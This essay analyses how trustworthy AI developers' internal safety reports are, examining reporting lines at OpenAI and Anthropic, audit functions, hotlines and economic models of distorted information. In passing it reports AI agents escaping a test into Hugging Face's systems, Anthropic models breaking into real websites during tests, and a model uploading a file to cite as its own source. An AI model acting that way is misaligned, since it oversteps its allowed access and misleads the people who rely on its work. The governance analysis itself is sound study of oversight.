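# How far reports from inside an AI developer's own reporting line can be trusted

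## Who reports to whom inside an AI developer

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or working against the developer's intentions. Company staff run most of the tests and write up the results for managers who also decide whether to train, use and sell the model. Outsiders learn the results mainly from what the company publishes. A *self-report* is a report by a unit, or by a whole company, on its own work or risks. A unit's *reporting line* is the chain of superiors through which its findings reach those who decide. The question is how far anyone should trust a self-report that has passed up a reporting line.

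Each company works from a *safety framework*, its own written rules linking measured capabilities to required safeguards. The two most relevant here are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report test results and safety judgements. A *risk report* is a developer's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and must explain in it why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks.

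The law now requires some of this reporting. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, by Miles Kodama and Michael Chen (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives company staff a summary of the rules. Under California's law SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to a million dollars for each breach of it. It must also send the state a summary, normally every quarter, of how it assesses catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. The company still writes the framework, the assessment and the summary.

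### From a test result to a written report

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer is testing how much a new model helps people with a basic science education through the steps towards a dangerous pathogen. The model is due for release in a few weeks, and it helps them much more than anyone had forecast. At this point she probably knows more about the finding than anyone above her, including how few people took part, which answers she had to grade by judgement, and whether a small change in the instructions makes the effect vanish. She writes the first account and makes decisions that no later reader will see, such as whether to rerun the test before telling anybody. A mild result would spare her some weeks of follow-up work and an unwelcome conversation.

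Her team lead reads the account, asks for changes and combines it with the results of other tests. The lead is probably responsible for meeting a schedule as well as for the science, and a mild finding doesn't delay the schedule.

The wording of a risk assessment can matter a good deal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets three tiers for biological and chemical risk. The lowest includes models that give "minor uplift", and the middle begins where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat. Tests inform the choice between "minor" and "meaningful", but a person has to make it. The stakes are similar under the older Preparedness Framework, which requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that OpenAI rates High, and while still in development for one it rates Critical.

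Anthropic attaches fewer automatic consequences to a threshold. It has stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future capability levels because it found them too rigid, and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. This makes the report more important, because the response now depends largely on the written argument, whereas under a fixed rule the report only needs to contain an accurate measurement.

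At OpenAI, the finding then goes into a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of a standard set of automated tests and "any noteworthy observations" that bear on how to read them. OpenAI does not state in that passage who compiles the report or who judges what is noteworthy. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how the harm could come about, how well the planned protections work and how much risk remains. At Anthropic, the company's own subject experts assess the risk and draft the risk report. Other staff then comment on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The drafters may revise in response, but the comments also go up with the report, including those the drafters disagreed with.

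### Who decides

OpenAI's reports go to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms. It can also make decisions without the group, and OpenAI says the SAG cannot "filibuster". The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A member who thinks the pathogen result is serious therefore has to tell the people who appointed her that their launch should wait, but nobody has a reason to argue with her if she thinks it is mild.

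The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the leadership. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and require reports and information from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. Directors gain less directly from a mild finding than the chief executive does, though it spares them a confrontation. Their bigger problem is that the information they can demand under the framework comes from the people they oversee.

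These arrangements are changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In July, a group of the company's AI agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, that same month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), still mentions both the SAG and the SSC, but it says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under the 2025 text, the SAG reviews every release within the framework's scope. The newer wording may be looser because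 it also covers training and internal use.

Bad news can pass up this chain and reach the public. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the first model it had rated so high. OpenAI adopted stricter safeguards as a result. This is only one case, and it is unusual because a model that can find unknown security flaws by itself is also an impressive product, while a finding that a model deceives its users would have no such appeal.

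At Anthropic the draft goes, with the staff comments, to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the member of staff who answers for carrying out the policy. These two decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next with the model. They thus mark the report and also run the plans that a bad report would upset. The chief executive has the most to gain from a mild finding, since releases bring revenue and delays help competitors. The RSO's position is mixed. The job is to uphold the policy, but it also includes approving releases, interpreting the policy when it is unclear, and receiving complaints that the company has broken it. (Staff can take such a complaint to an executive outside the RSO's line instead, and at least one board member receives it if it concerns the RSO.)

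The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees independent of management, normally receive the report, the decision and the staff comments only after approval. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

Anthropic's main protection against a false report may be the number of people who read it. At least 200 employees must receive the final version unredacted. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff received the unredacted version; they now get one with minimal redactions. A crude falsehood would be risky in front of 200 colleagues, some of whom ran the tests. Those colleagues would find it much harder to object if the drafters described a finding in milder terms than the researcher would have chosen.

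### What the public receives and who can order an outside check

The public gets an edited version. OpenAI may redact or summarise what it discloses to protect intellectual property or safety, among other things. Anthropic may redact its risk reports for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but it has to disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. Both companies have an interest in how customers, investors and regulators read what they publish.

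The rules on what the documents must cover matter as much as the redactions. If the model in the imagined case goes on sale, the pathogen finding belongs in its system card and in the next risk report. If Anthropic keeps the model for internal use, the finding alone does not require either document to cover the model, because the policy's triggers for internal models concern misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and automated research, not weapons. Where a trigger does apply, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the risk is significantly higher, rather than within 30 days of a researcher first seeing it.

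An outside check on a finding depends on who has the power to request one. At OpenAI, the SAG may seek an independent expert opinion on the evidence, and the company commits to bringing in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The framework does not list commissioning an outside check among the SSC's powers, although the SSC, as a board committee, may have that power from another source. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire and promised them deep access to its models, code and researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is a step towards embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company.

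At Anthropic, the Trust has the clearest power. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and the company needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted with disapproval that the Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report (thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Without such a request, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if (1) the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and (2) the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. A model crosses that threshold if it could, roughly, replace all of the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the first condition "a very high bar". The RSO, the chief executive, the board and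 the Trust can each declare the second condition met. Anthropic also commissions a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

Kodama and Chen explain that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must engage independent evaluators for a new model even if nobody requests it, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. These evaluators examine the model, not whether the company reported honestly to its own board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was checking that kind of governance. They propose an internal audit unit that would examine other units and report to the board.

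### What it means to trust a report

Trusting the report on the pathogen test can mean trusting that it is accurate, complete, or on time. It is accurate if the scores and descriptions match what the researcher saw. It is complete if it also includes anything that would change a reader's mind, such as a second run that came out worse or a colleague's dissent. It is on time if it arrives before the decision is made.

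Accuracy is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, because a false statement can contradict other evidence, while an omission leaves no statement to compare. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming things that it could have kept quiet, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He could not have confirmed that by reading the disclosures more carefully.

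Even an accurate report can reach the public late. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in unintended ways. In one, from October 2025, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file to a public hosting service and then tried to cite it (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). OpenAI disclosed this incident to the public eleven months after it happened.

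The reporting line is at fault for a gap in a report only if someone lower down knew the missing information. Some of Anthropic's models reached the open internet during tests and broke into real websites, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back through its records. Nobody had softened or withheld the finding on its way up, because nobody had noticed the break-ins until then.

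It also matters who receives the report, because the leadership and the public read different documents, and one can be misled without the other. If the team lead understates the pathogen result, the chief executive decides on bad information, and the company may then repeat the error in the system card in good faith. If the lead passes the result on accurately but the company redacts it, only the public is misled. Outside reviewers of the published document may catch the redaction, but to catch the lead's understatement, someone has to compare what the leadership read with what the researcher found.

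There are three broad views on how much trust is due:

- Internal reports deserve reliance if the company arranges them well, because its own staff know the models best and good rules can protect their candour.
- A reporting line distorts by its structure, because at each step the person passing a finding upward has some reason to make it milder.
- Outside checkers do not cure the distortion, because they depend on the company for access and so become part of the same chain.

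People who hold these views disagree about whether the distortion affects only tone or is large enough to change decisions, whether outside checks correct it, and whether an insider who sees a finding disappear can go around the reporting chain. The evidence from OpenAI on the last question is disputed. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed wrote to its board, Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, the Financial Express reported.

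## The case for relying on internal reports

People who defend internal reports argue that staff know more than outsiders can, and that a company can get this knowledge to the people who make decisions. In the pathogen example, an outsider who received only the researcher's scores would have to guess which of her decisions were worth asking about. This argument doesn't require company staff to be unusually honest.

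Gomez and colleagues apply the same reasoning to auditors. Outside teams lack deep knowledge of a developer's systems and safety culture, so they have trouble telling whether a safeguard works in practice or only on paper. Auditors who work at the developer every day can see how people actually follow a procedure, and can find out months later whether a team made the fixes it promised.

Insiders are also faster than outside assessors. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. An outsider who first needs a contract, a security clearance and some weeks to learn the systems could easily finish after the company has replaced the model.

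Some of the evidence is secret for good reasons. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A detailed account of how a filter works helps people get around it. Even an honest developer therefore has reason to show outsiders less than it shows employees who already work inside its security systems.

Defenders add that leaders have a selfish reason to want accurate reports from their staff. If the chief executive releases a model because of a softened report and the model then helps somebody do harm, the company may face lawsuits, fines and lost customers. This argument is strongest for harms that would fall mostly on the company. A pandemic would do far more damage to everyone else than any developer could pay for, so a company that weighed only its own losses would investigate less carefully than it should.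 Self-interest also gives leaders a reason to hear bad news but not to publish it, although companies sometimes do publish it, as Anthropic did with a gap in its own classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

### Why findings go through a manager at all

Even if the researcher knows most, it makes sense for her to send her finding through a team lead, partly because a chief executive cannot read everything. *Strategic Recruiting and the Chain of Command* (Friebel and Raith, 2000) gives a less obvious reason: if subordinates can go over a manager's head, the manager has a motive to hire weaker ones.

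The two economists set out a model with three people, which runs as follows:

1. A top manager hires a middle manager, who may be good or bad at the job. He soon learns which he is, but she doesn't.
2. The middle manager recruits a subordinate and chooses how hard to look for a good one.
3. The two of them produce a joint result, which succeeds or fails. The top manager sees the result but not who contributed what.
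4. If the subordinate is good and the middle manager is bad, the subordinate tries to tell the top manager. The message gets through with probability φ. A strict chain of command means φ = 0, and a completely open door means φ = 1.
5. If the message arrives, the top manager promotes the subordinate into the middle manager's job. If it doesn't, she keeps him after a success and replaces him after a failure.

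A strong subordinate makes a bad middle manager's team more likely to succeed, but with probability φ also exposes the manager. Suppose the team succeeds with probability *s* if he hires a strong subordinate and *w* if he hires a weak one. He then keeps his job with probability (1 − φ)*s* or *w*, respectively. Leaving aside the effort of recruiting, he does better with a weak subordinate when φ is greater than 1 − *w*/*s*.

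Suppose that *s* is 60% and *w* is 30%. Under a strict chain, he keeps his job 60% of the time with a strong subordinate and 30% with a weak one, so he looks for a strong one. With an open door, he always loses his job if his subordinate is strong, so he looks for a weak one. His preference switches when messages get through half the time. A good middle manager doesn't have this worry, because no subordinate can show that she is better than he is.

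Friebel and Raith prove that a strict chain is more profitable than complete openness if (1) the top manager cannot control whom the middle manager recruits, (2) future results matter no more than present ones, and (3) openness has no benefit except exposing bad managers. If any of these conditions fails, complete openness can be better. An intermediate amount of openness can also be best.

All three conditions look doubtful for safety findings at an AI developer. Senior staff can take part in hiring. A missed danger could matter far more later than a smooth launch does now. Most importantly, knowing that an AI model helps with pathogens is useful whether or not the team lead manages well. So under the theoretical model, a company has some reason to restrict complaints about managers and much less reason to restrict findings about its AI. In practice the two overlap, because a researcher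 who reports that her lead played down a result is also complaining about her lead.

The model also assumes that the middle manager loses income when he loses his post and that the company cannot compensate him, but a real company could change these conditions. If it can verify results, it can promise severance pay to a manager it replaces despite a success. A large enough payment removes his motive to hire badly. Open communication is then the best policy, unless his job pays so much more than the alternative that the severance is too expensive. Taking away his power to hire would help less, because he could still give a strong subordinate poor evaluations, take credit for her ideas or keep information from her.

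Friebel and Raith's argument is theoretical, and they offer no data that test it. Even if they are right, the chain of command protects recruitment by blocking true reports that a middle manager is bad at his job. Their model can explain why a sensible company would keep a chain of command, but it gives no reason to think that the reports passed up the chain are accurate. Defenders of internal reports rely on other people inside the company to check that.

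### Three lines of checking

A common scheme divides this work into three lines. The first line is the people who do the work and are responsible for its risks, the second is separate risk staff who challenge them, and the third is internal audit, which examines both groups and reports to the board. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) recommended a version of this for higher-risk uses of AI in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Whoever deploys the AI would set out its benefits, controls, test results and remaining risk, and separate staff would then validate the assessment. In the pathogen example, the researcher and her team lead belong to the first line. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer have roughly the role of the second.

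The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories for something similar. They must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring the most serious risks, and for giving the board, or another suitable independent body, assurance that the whole process is adequate. Assurance here means a statement backed by evidence that the company's controls work. A large company counts as compliant if it meets these conditions, among others:

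- A board committee oversees the process.
- The executives who run research and products manage the risks.
- A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors them.
- A head of internal audit, or someone in an equivalent role, reports to the board on whether the process is adequate.

The Code does not require an internal audit unit, and Gomez and colleagues point out that companies can choose who does the assurance work and how. A company can also adopt the right wording without much thought. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains text that any developer may copy, including a section that allocates these responsibilities. METR warns that it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

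### How an internal audit would work

The head of the unit, usually called the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board. This probably makes little difference unless the board also decides who is appointed to the job and whether they are dismissed. If the chief executive could replace the head, the head would have much the same reasons for caution as the team lead.

Under the procedure Gomez and colleagues describe, the head ranks the company's risks by likelihood and severity, works out how each could come about, and lists the controls meant to stop it. The head then proposes an audit plan, which the board or one of its committees approves. In an illustrative plan, the auditors spend 100 days in the first quarter on the company's tests for dangerous cyber abilities and 80 days in the third quarter on its incident response.

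During each audit, internal auditors ask whether a control would work if people followed it, and whether people do follow it. They send their findings to management and the board together, so managers can respond to a finding but can't stop the board from seeing it. Each finding comes with a severity rating, a recommendation, management's response and the name of whoever has to fix the problem. The auditors later check that the fix happened. In one invented example, a company could not investigate an incident properly because its retention rules had already deleted the relevant logs.

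Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels at which auditors can work. The table applies each of them to the pathogen test.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they might do about the pathogen test | Cost, and how long findings stay valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests and safeguards really measure or block what they should | Rerun the test and regrade the answers | High cost; findings date quickly |
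| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | Check that the logs include every run, even those the researcher discarded | Medium cost; findings last longer |
| Governance | Who decides, on what information, and whether public statements are sound | Compare the researcher's first account with what the chief executive read | Low cost; findings last longest |

The governance level is the most relevant to reporting lines, since it includes the comparison that could expose a softened finding. It is not enough alone, because auditors could approve a tidy decision process while a safeguard was failing. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that attackers broke into in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but it had not fixed known security flaws. An audit of systems can establish whether a company would notice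 a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

A company can staff the unit with its own employees, an outside firm, or a mixture of the two. Employees know the systems and already have clearance, but outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to more secrets, knows less about the company, and may also hope to sell it consulting services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture in which an employee heads the unit and brings in outside specialists for particular audits, while the most sensitive material stays with internal staff. A company can also change its approach over time. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, moved to a mixture, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

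Timing is a harder problem. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, and a developer that releases a model every 110 days would put out three between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping yearly audits for governance, repeating audits of fast-changing areas after serious incidents, and using software to check records such as logs continuously. More frequent audits take up the time of the same safety staff whose work the auditors want to protect. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and the model in the pathogen example is due for release in a few weeks. Internal audit would therefore seldom catch a softened report before the decision that depends on it. It could still make softening riskier, because the team lead would know that somebody may compare the drafts later.

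The auditors' access determines how much their conclusions are worth. Professional standards call for access to whatever they need, including organisation charts, test procedures, incident records, staff interviews and the models themselves. Without interviews and incident records, they can confirm that a policy exists but not that anyone follows it, and they cannot audit a model at all without technical access. A company can reduce the risk of theft by having them work in a sealed, monitored environment for a limited time. If it still withholds something important, Gomez and colleagues say the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. To compare two versions of a report, auditors need drafts and interviews but not the model's weights, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse that check.

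### Auditors are employees too

The main objection is that internal auditors work for the company they audit. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see an in-house audit as "marking one's own homework". The auditors draw salaries from the company and may own shares in it, so a finding that delays a launch can cost them money. Auditors who come from a technical or safety team may have to judge controls they recently helped design, unless the company makes them wait before auditing that area.

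Reporting to the board removes some of the pressure on internal auditors. The team lead can't edit their report, and the audit head's future doesn't depend on the lead or the chief executive if the board alone decides it. Auditors also have a reason to find problems, since one who reports none for years may start to look unnecessary, whereas a team lead with none to report looks successful. The board gains as well, because a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have its own staff to ask.

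Audit may even avoid the recruitment problem in Friebel and Raith's model, where a bad manager hires weak subordinates only because they cannot prove that he is bad. Friebel and Raith note that he would gain nothing by this if any subordinate could expose him. An auditor who can examine the manager's work directly and doesn't want his job comes close to that case. Audit would only partly solve the problem, because auditors learn a good deal from interviews, and a strong subordinate would probably tell them more.

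Reporting to the board doesn't remove the auditors' financial stake in the company or make directors act on what they read. It also helps less where a founder dominates the board, since the findings then go to the person whose plans they threaten. The public still can't see the findings, which is one reason Gomez and colleagues want outside specialists to take part. Critics of external audit have long suspected that being seen to have an audit matters more to an organisation's legitimacy than what the audit contains. Schuett (2023), who argues for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, thinks the same could be true of internal audit.

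So a reporting line to the board deals fairly well with pressure from managers, but poorly with interests that everyone in the company shares. If the team lead softens the pathogen result to protect a schedule, a good audit unit has a reasonable chance of eventually finding out. But if the whole company, including its directors, would rather believe that the model is safe, the auditors will probably want to believe it too.

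### What hotlines suggest

Auditors still depend on staff who are willing to talk. Many companies run hotlines where employees can report problems to management anonymously, and the EU's Code lists active use of internal reporting channels as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. Heavy use could mean that employees trust the company to respond, but it could also mean that a lot is going wrong.

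*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses unusually good data from nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The reports came from a firm that sells hotline systems, which Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* identifies as NAVEX Global. The firm has an obvious interest in the findings, although Stubben and Welch are university professors. They measured how actively each company's employees used the system, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with the company's later legal troubles.

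Companies with busier hotlines later had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average user and a heavy one, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlement costs in the following year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, cites the 2020 article as finding that government fines were also fewer and smaller where employees made more reports. In the earlier version, busier hotlines were not associated with more complaints to regulators.

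Stubben and Welch found that more internal reports went with fewer lawsuits, and they think hotlines let managers deal with trouble before it reaches a court. The finding counts against the idea that many reports simply mean many problems, because if serious misconduct drove both reports and lawsuits, the two should rise together.

But a well-run company might both encourage its staff to speak up and give people fewer reasons to sue, in which case the hotline itself might prevent very little. The professors' data make this plausible, because busier hotlines were more common at profitable and long-established companies, and less common at companies with weak governance or signs of manipulated earnings. Nobody assigned hotlines to companies at random, so the study can't separate the effect of a hotline from the effect of management that promotes one.

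A hotline that receives few or no reports is not reassuring. In an article that NAVEX Global (2018) republished, Stubben and Welch reported that many executive teams had told compliance officers that their goal was to receive no reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling employees that the hotline exists, or by making them uncomfortable about using it.

Even if hotlines prevent lawsuits, they do so by giving management information that has not passed through an employee's immediate superior. The study therefore supports adding a second route to the ordinary reporting line, but offers little evidence that reports on the ordinary line are reliable. Hotline reports also tend to concern things like theft, harassment and false accounts, where an employee can usually point to a broken rule. The researcher in the pathogen example may be able to report only that a team lead preferred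 the word "minor" to "meaningful", which breaks no clear rule.

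## The case that incentives distort what travels upward

Economists have argued since the 1960s that a reporting line loses and distorts information even if everyone in it thinks clearly and responds sensibly to their own incentives. A team lead who softens a finding therefore need not be dishonest or careless. Part of the problem is *filtering*, in which each level passes on only part of what it received. The rest arises because the person reporting often wants the reader to believe something slightly different from the truth.

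### Loss at every link

The American economist Gordon Tullock drew partly on nine years in the US Foreign Service for *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). He used the phrase "whispering down the lane" for the way messages become distorted as people pass them on. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he argued that error grows exponentially with the number of people who pass a message on, and also with the message's complexity.

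If each of six links in a reporting line drops half of the information it receives, (1/2)⁶ of the original arrives, or about 1.6%. Half is an arbitrary figure, but smaller losses compound too, and six links that each keep 90% lose almost half in total. Eugene Steuerle, a former US Treasury official, uses a rule of thumb, not a measurement, that each layer of review approves an idea with probability 0.7. He once worked four levels below the president, so by his rule about a quarter of his ideas would have reached the president.

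Much of the loss is innocent. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites the political economist Anthony Downs's observation that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can hear from. A chief executive who hears from many teams therefore needs short reports, and somebody has to shorten them. In the pathogen example, the small number of participants and the grading of answers by judgement would probably be among the first details cut. The chief executive could ask about them, but according to a second article on Econlib, clearing up a misunderstanding is harder when the decision-maker doesn't talk to the experts directly.

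Officials also have motives to distort what they tell their superiors. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, claimed that they inevitably do so, and that under many common conditions the distortions add up from level to level. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy may then receive a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already thought. Downs published the full theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

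Downs was writing about "bureaus", large organisations whose output has no market price. An AI company as a whole isn't a bureau, because it sells its models. But Downs said a department of a commercial company could count as one, and gave Chevrolet's public relations department as an example. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities fits the definition fairly well, because customers don't buy its reports and managers have to judge its work by something other than sales.

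Anthony Downs didn't assume that all officials are selfish. Besides "climbers", who want power, income and prestige, he described "zealots", who are loyal to a narrow policy or idea. A safety researcher could be a zealot and overstate a danger that her team lead then plays down. The chief executive couldn't tell how far the two errors had cancelled out.

### How much silence tells the board

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious problem. If it does, the researcher notices and sends a warning, which has an 80% chance of getting past each of five links in the reporting chain. OpenAI's chain has roughly five links, from the team lead to the board's committee. That is not many. Even when criticising the height of the US federal hierarchy, the American think tank Brookings put the number of layers considered appropriate at six to ten.

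If nobody raises false alarms, the board can work out what silence means as follows:

1. A warning about a real problem arrives with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.
2. The board therefore hears nothing in 67% of the cases where there is a problem, and in all of the cases where there isn't.
3. The overall probability of silence is 0.1 × 0.67 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.967.
4. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a problem given silence is 0.067 divided by 0.967, which is just under 7%.

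Hearing no warning therefore lowers the board's estimate only from 10% to just under 7%, so directors who treat silence as proof of safety will be wrong about one time in 14.

Suppose a second channel doesn't depend on the first, such as an auditor who examines the original test records and catches half of all serious problems. If there is a problem, the probability that neither channel reports it is 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.34. When neither reports a problem, the probability that one exists is therefore 0.034 divided by 0.934, or about 3.6%. The auditor's silence alone would have lowered the estimate to 5.3%. A check that misses half of all problems is more informative than the whole five-link chain, provided that it begins with the original records.

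Suppose instead that the board hires a consultant to read the report that reached the chief executive. If the warning disappeared on the way up, the consultant will not find it either, so the consultant's silence leaves the probability of a problem at just under 7%. Directors who mistook the consultant for an independent check as good as the auditor would put it at 3.6%, about half the true figure. McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, warns of the same mistake in intelligence work. An analyst who counts the original observations again as new ones will seem to have enough evidence for a decision that the data don't support.

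Many real checks fall between these cases. For example, a reviewer might catch every warning that survives the first three links, but about 49% of warnings have disappeared by then. If neither this reviewer nor the chain reports a problem, the probability that one exists is 5.1%, which is higher than if the mediocre auditor had checked the original records and found nothing.

Filtering does usefully stop false alarms. Suppose that researchers also raise false alarms about 20% of sound models, and that each link stops half of these. Among 1,000 models, researchers would send up 100 true warnings and 180 false ones, of which about 33 true and 6 false would reach the board. Roughly 36% of the warnings are true at the bottom of the chain and 85% at the top. The board can therefore take an alarm seriously, but when it receives none, the chance of a serious problem is still about 7%. Whether the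 filtering is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a serious problem than to delay a sound model.

### Why only coarse claims are believable

The arithmetic above treats the loss of a warning as a matter of chance. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who chooses what to say and a receiver who knows that the sender has an interest in the outcome. Economists call this *cheap talk*, because the message costs nothing to send and the receiver can't verify it. The simplest version of the model, applied to the team lead and the chief executive, goes like this:

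1. The lead (the sender) learns how safe a new model is on a scale from 0, very dangerous, to 1, entirely safe. Every value was equally likely beforehand.
2. The lead sends the chief executive (the receiver) a message.
3. The chief executive decides how freely to release the model, on the same scale. The chief executive wants this decision to match the true value, while the lead wants it to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias.
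4. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the decision and the one they wanted. Both know the size of *b*.

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the true value is 0.4. If the chief executive believed exact numbers, the lead would report 0.5. If the chief executive foresaw this and subtracted 0.1, the lead would report 0.6, and so on, so no exact number is believable.

A cruder report can be trusted. Suppose the lead wants a decision 0.1 above the true value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can say only whether that value is below or above 0.3. The chief executive acts on the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A lead whose model is really at 0.25 wants a decision of 0.35. Saying "above" would overshoot that by more than saying "below" would undershoot it, so the lead truthfully says "below". At 0.35, the lead wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65 than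 to 0.15, and truthfully says "above".

At the border between two categories, the lead must be indifferent between them, so each category has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* categories, these extra widths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must be less than 1 for all the categories to fit on the scale. The number of categories is the largest *N* that satisfies this condition.

| Bias *b* | Value of 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* | Categories | Ranges | Share of the receiver's uncertainty removed |
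|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 for *N* = 3, 1.2 for *N* = 4 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 for *N* = 2, 1.2 for *N* = 3 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1 for *N* = 2 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

(The last column measures uncertainty by the variance, which is the chief executive's average squared error.)

In the last row, where the bias is 0.25, the chief executive learns nothing from anything the lead writes, even though the two still agree on a lot, including that more dangerous models need tighter restrictions.

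The categories also get wider towards the safe end. With a bias of 0.05, the lead can credibly report that a model is among the most dangerous 13%, but the most favourable credible report covers more than half the scale. A precise admission of danger therefore deserves more weight than a precise reassurance.

These are the best results that cheap talk allows. If the chief executive ignores the reports, the lead has no reason to write them carefully, and nothing gets through at any level of bias. Crawford and Sobel show that before the sender learns the facts, both parties prefer the outcome with the most categories, and that the receiver does better in this outcome when their preferences are closer. The bias also hurts the lead, who would do better on average by credibly promising to tell the exact truth but has no way to do so.

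AI developers report risk in a few tiers, as OpenAI does for biological risk, but this isn't good evidence for the cheap-talk model. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, by Richard Cyert and James March (1963), gives a more innocent explanation, which the teaching text *Information and Communications* quotes. An organisation sorts possible events into a small number of classes, and if its decision rule chooses between two options, it will tend to use two classes. The cheap-talk model is more helpful for judging the wording staff add to the tier. If a lead who wants to release an AI model writes that it is "comfortably" below a threshold, the chief executive should give the adverb little weight.

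### Telling the boss what the boss believes

The cheap-talk model assumes that the lead wants a freer release. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, instead derives a motive to distort from the ordinary management problem of getting employees to work hard when a superior's opinion is the only measure of the quality of their work.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains how rewarding accuracy can lead employees to report what the boss already believes. A boss who needs to know some number has a rough estimate of it, and an employee can work to produce a more accurate one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This works well as long as the employee doesn't know that estimate, because the best way to come close to it is to find the true number. But once the employee can pick up hints about the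 boss's opinion, the employee earns the most by shifting the report towards it.

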